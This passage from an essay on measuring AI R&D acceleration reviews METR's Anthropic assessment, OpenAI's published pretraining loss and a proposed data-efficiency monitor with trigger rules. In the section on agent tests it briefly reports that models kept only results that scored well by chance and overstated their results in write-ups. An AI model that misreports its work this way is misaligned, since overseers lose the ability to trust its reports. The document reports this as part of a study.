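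METR had much better access for its next assessment, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

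The public evidence for this comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. PyTorchKR's Korean summary of METR's assessment, *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), reports that the yearly gain rose from 15 points to 29, a 1.9-fold increase (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the scores gave increases of 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, and including models from all developers gave 1.4-fold. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from AI.

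METR probably saw better evidence than it could publish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the data Anthropic provided, which included measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, and forecasts for a future model. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. PyTorchKR adds that the contract originally included a check on how Anthropic divides its compute, but Anthropic removed it from the scope partway through.

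Without that evidence, outsiders can't easily rule out other explanations. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Capability scores can't settle whether this is the explanation, but measuring pretraining and reinforcement learning separately might.

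People can also dispute whether a threshold based on a single number has been crossed. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public risk report in August described its acceleration as not yet twofold. The private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical importance and is much smaller than the uncertainty, so a threshold should account for the whole plausible range.

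An efficiency measure might also show acceleration more clearly than a capability score. Suppose bigger computers and better methods each initially contribute half of the growth in effective compute, measured in doublings. If total growth doubles while compute grows at its old rate, methods must be improving three times as fast. If methods initially contribute two thirds, they must be improving 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses this range to estimate how much more productive researchers must have become. In a simple model where labour and experimental compute matter equally, tripling the rate of improvement takes nine times the effective labour. Cotra also allows for good ideas becoming harder to find and estimates that productivity has risen about tenfold, close to the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic staff report informally.

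Such estimates depend heavily on the model used. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that staff were merging eight times as much code a day, and calculated that coding agents had made researchers more than twice as productive. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and noted that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

### Measuring how much research AI does

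Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose metrics for how far AI has automated AI research and what follows from it. They recommend different starting points for different groups:

| Who | What to find out | Suggested measures |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research | Tests of AI research skills, staff surveys |
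| Companies | Whether people can still oversee the research | AI use in high-stakes decisions, researchers' use of time, lists of what AI systems may do |
| Companies | How much research AI really does | Researcher headcount, division of compute, capital's share of research spending |
| Governments | The same trends across the industry | Confidential reports, possibly combined across companies |
| Independent groups | What public information shows | Estimates of headcount and compute use |

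Capital's share of spending is the fraction spent on things such as computers rather than staff. If it rises, AI may be replacing human work. Chan and colleagues recommend combining metrics because each has weaknesses. For example, more AI involvement in high-stakes decisions would be especially worrying if AI-written research code also had more errors.

None of these starting points measures data efficiency. They could show AI taking over more of the research without showing whether anyone had found a better way for AI to learn. Most of them might not change at all if a small group of people discovered a new algorithm, as in Byrnes's scenario.

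Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* similarly reports how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee their actions and how the company allocates compute. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Those evaluators would be well placed to run an efficiency monitor. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company is also working on a policy framework for the pace of development.

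### Can AI find efficiency gains by itself?

METR's expenditure horizon tests this directly by comparing what agents and people achieve for the same money. The earlier figure of about $2,500 in human labour for each 1% improvement on the NanoGPT speedrun came partly from interviews with two prolific contributors. Their answers implied about 16 hours of work at $150 an hour. METR gave agents a record-setting entry from March 2026, which finished training in about 86 seconds, and let them look for improvements.

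Even at the longest horizon, about $3,000, an agent makes training only about 1.2% faster before people become the better investment. METR says its set-up was probably inefficient, since experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, but cheaper experiments wouldn't have changed the horizons dramatically.

METR also reran the agents' final programs, and the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared because those models had only kept versions that scored well by chance. Even for the best models, METR thinks the contest's maintainers would have accepted only about 70% of the changes. Any efficiency monitor also has to deal with lucky results, because a researcher who tries many methods and reports the best result will usually overstate it.

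Epoch AI set a harder test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After running thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that models can invent such methods.

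These results are compatible with METR's view that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's acceleration, because AI can make human researchers much faster before it can invent good methods on its own. METR notes that its time horizon doesn't cover people working with AI. Repeating both tests on each new model could show when AI starts finding large efficiency gains without human help. The tests need tasks that the models haven't trained on, with solutions they haven't seen and results that are easy to check.

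### Laboratories start publishing loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published its pretraining loss over time, which is much closer to an efficiency measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presents the data and proposes loss as a shared basis for safety standards. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. Given "I really like", a model assigns some probability to the next word, "chocolate". The loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so 50% gives 0.69 and 10% gives 2.30. OpenAI reports the average loss over every token in the test text and calls it log-perplexity.

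OpenAI tested 13 models on the same unseen text from its codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

The fall in losses could reflect better learning methods, but also larger runs or better text. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a stock of unused computing power within a few months. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the fall came from larger runs. To calculate a data multiplier, outsiders would also need to know how much text each model used and how a reference method performed on the same text.

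*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists other problems. OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, which affects the average loss per token. The sample of test text is also small, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

The curve also shows that models can improve a lot with little change in loss. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) likewise reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. More recently, loss broke from its trend while general capability indexes didn't. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet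 mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has suggested that models may differ in how well they use several output tokens, but this is still a hypothesis.

Pachocki proposed that laboratories agree on limits for loss and other measures, and not go past each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Two of these, in Lorica's summary, are that laboratories would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

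Tracking a laboratory's data multiplier would help most while the laboratory is stopped at a loss limit. The laboratory could keep improving its methods in small experiments, which would raise its data multiplier while its published loss stayed the same. Anyone who could see the multiplier would know to expect a large improvement when the limit ended.

### A monitor, step by step

A useful monitor would keep the text fixed and change only the learning method. The design proposed below combines the basic procedure for measuring a data multiplier with safeguards against the problems described above.

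1. Freeze a reference method. An outside evaluator chooses an open training recipe, tunes it thoroughly and never changes it, so that results from different years remain comparable.
2. Fix the training text. Every method learns from the same collection. If a developer uses another model to write text or teach the new one, that model's training data counts too.
3. Keep the test text secret. The evaluator uses documents written after the training collection was closed, in several subjects. Measuring loss per character instead of per token allows fair comparisons between models that divide text differently.
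4. Train at several data sizes, each ten times the last. The reference also needs larger runs than the new method, so that the evaluator can find matching losses without extrapolating.
5. Repeat the runs with different random seeds to measure noise, then rerun the most promising methods from scratch.
6. Record compute along with data. This gives the data multiplier m, the extra compute per parameter and token k, and the net compute gain m/k.
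7. Test learning from a few examples in sensitive fields. The evaluator fine-tunes models on 10, 30, 100 or more examples and records how many they need to reach a fixed score. Harmless tasks that use similar skills can serve for most of this work, with hazardous material kept in a secure facility.
8. Apply a rule that everyone agreed on before seeing the results.

Rerunning promising results matters because laboratories test so many methods. If a laboratory tries 200 useless methods a year and each has a 2.5% chance of looking good by luck, it will average five false alarms a year. If each of those then has to pass an independent rerun with the same error rate, the average falls to one every eight years.

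A rule could look like this, where f is the fraction of hazardous text that a filter leaves in the training data:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Net compute gain below 2 at every size | Record it |
| Net compute gain of 2 to 4 | Repeat at a larger size and test the experimental models for dangerous abilities |
| Net compute gain above 4, measured or plausible at the size of the next large run | Tell an outside evaluator, and complete safeguards and full tests at intermediate sizes before the large run |
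| Multiplier in a sensitive field close to 1/f | Retest the filter and restrict who can fine-tune the model |

The value of 4 comes from Anthropic's 2025 rule, which required full testing after progress worth a fourfold increase in effective compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that increase takes about ten months. The right values are debatable, but a laboratory should choose them before it has a valuable new method to protect. Where text is scarce, m is a better trigger than m/k, because a developer may be willing to pay for the extra compute.

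### A worked illustration

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the losses of the reference method fit the curve

L = 1.8 + 1.2/D^0.25

where D is the number of training tokens in billions. A laboratory tests a new method that needs twice as much compute per parameter and token, so k is 2. With 1 billion tokens, it reaches a loss of 2.649. The reference needs (1.2/(2.649 − 1.8))^4 = 4 billion tokens to match that, so m is 4.

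| Training tokens | Reference loss | New method's loss | Data multiplier (m) | Net compute gain (m/k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.934 | 3.421 | 3.0 (2.9 to 3.1) | 1.5 |
| 1 billion | 3.000 | 2.649 | 4.0 (3.8 to 4.2) | 2.0 |
| 10 billion | 2.475 | 2.231 | 6.0 (5.4 to 6.7) | 3.0 |

The ranges apply if individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.01 and the laboratory averages five runs of each method. The difference between the two averages is then uncertain by about 0.012. This uncertainty matters more at larger sizes, where the reference curve is flatter and a small change in loss corresponds to a large change in the amount of data.

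The largest measured net gain is 3, which warrants only a larger experiment and some tests. But the multiplier doubled as the data grew a hundredfold. If the next large run uses 10 trillion tokens and the multiplier keeps growing at the same rate, it will reach about 17, for a net gain of 8.5, equivalent to 16 months of growth in compute. If the multiplier stays at 6, the net gain will stay at 3, equivalent to eight months. A net gain above 4 is therefore plausible at that size, so the stricter response applies until a larger experiment rules it out.

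That experiment would be harder to interpret. With 100 billion tokens, the new method should reach a loss of about 2.02 if the multiplier is still growing and 2.04 if it has stopped, a gap not much larger than the uncertainty. To check the higher multiplier without extrapolating, the evaluator would have to train the reference on about 850 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that takes roughly 2×10^23 operations, about 1% of the compute used for GPT-4. A frontier laboratory could easily supply that much compute, but many independent groups couldn't.

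The laboratory also tests fine-tuning on a harmless task that resembles troubleshooting a laboratory protocol. A model trained with the reference method needs 800 worked examples to pass, and one trained with the new method needs 100, so the multiplier for this skill is 8. If the developer's filter leaves a tenth of the hazardous text, training on that text with the new method could have the same effect as training on up to 80% of the original collection with the reference method. The filter would then have lost most of its effect, so the developer should retest it even if the general result turns out to be a false alarm.

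If all this happens before the large run starts, the warning comes at least one full run length before the run ends. According to gw, outside estimates of how long the largest runs take are usually three to four months.

### Trade secrets

A laboratory is unlikely to share its best training method, but an evaluator doesn't need it. The laboratory could train on the evaluator's text on its own computers while the evaluator watches the runs and checks the losses. The evaluator would take away only the data sizes, m, and k. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive metrics confidentially to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals. But totals would hide a breakthrough at a single company, so an efficiency monitor would also need company-level reports.

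METR's experience is a reason to settle the terms of an evaluation in advance. If the contract lists the numbers that the evaluator may publish and the checks that the company can't cancel, it is harder for the company to withhold inconvenient results. OpenAI's publication of its losses shows that some disclosure is possible. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them tells competitors more about OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

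### Gains that change with scale

Testing at several data sizes gives some protection against methods that look good only in small models or only in large ones. How the multiplier changes with data size can matter as much as the multiplier itself, as the transformer's history suggests.

Before each large run, evaluators should also record the loss they expect based on small experiments, then compare it with the result. Nobody outside the labs knows how often efficiency gains in small experiments carry over to frontier runs, so the first warnings would deserve only moderate confidence. After ten or twenty large runs, evaluators would have a measured error rate and could use it to adjust the trigger values.

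### Gaming

A frozen reference prevents a lab from choosing a weak or strong comparison to suit itself, and keeping the test text secret makes it harder to train for the test. If the text leaks, evaluators can detect the leak with a second, unused set, because scores on the first set will look too high by comparison.

It is harder to stop a lab from keeping its best method out of the monitor. If the lab accurately reports the compute and training text used for its next large model, an evaluator can estimate the loss that the declared methods should reach and compare it with the model's actual loss. A much lower actual loss would suggest an undeclared improvement. Better training text could have the same effect, so the evaluator would first need to retrain a small model on a sample of the lab's text.

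A company could also move its effort into reinforcement learning, where gains wouldn't change the pretraining loss. The monitor therefore needs a similar test for post-training. The test would start each method from the same frozen model and record how many practice problems, attempts and expert examples it needs to reach a fixed score. Such tests are less developed than loss measurements. Their results depend on the starting model and how often it already succeeds, and there are no established curves for comparing methods.

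### Publishing without spreading the method

Publishing an efficiency multiplier can help competitors even if the method stays secret. If a company announces a hundredfold data saving, others will know that such a method exists and that it is worth spending heavily to find. Public contests can reveal the methods too, as the speedrun does by publishing the code behind every record.

Keeping everything secret also prevents outsiders from checking the results. Readers of METR's assessment have to trust its judgement because they can't examine most of the evidence. A reasonable compromise would be to publish ordinary results after a delay and in broad ranges, such as "between 2 and 4". Results above the trigger would go immediately and confidentially to a government evaluator, who could check them and decide how much to tell the public. Rivals would get little help with routine improvements,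 and the authorities would have some time to prepare before news of a major one set off a race.
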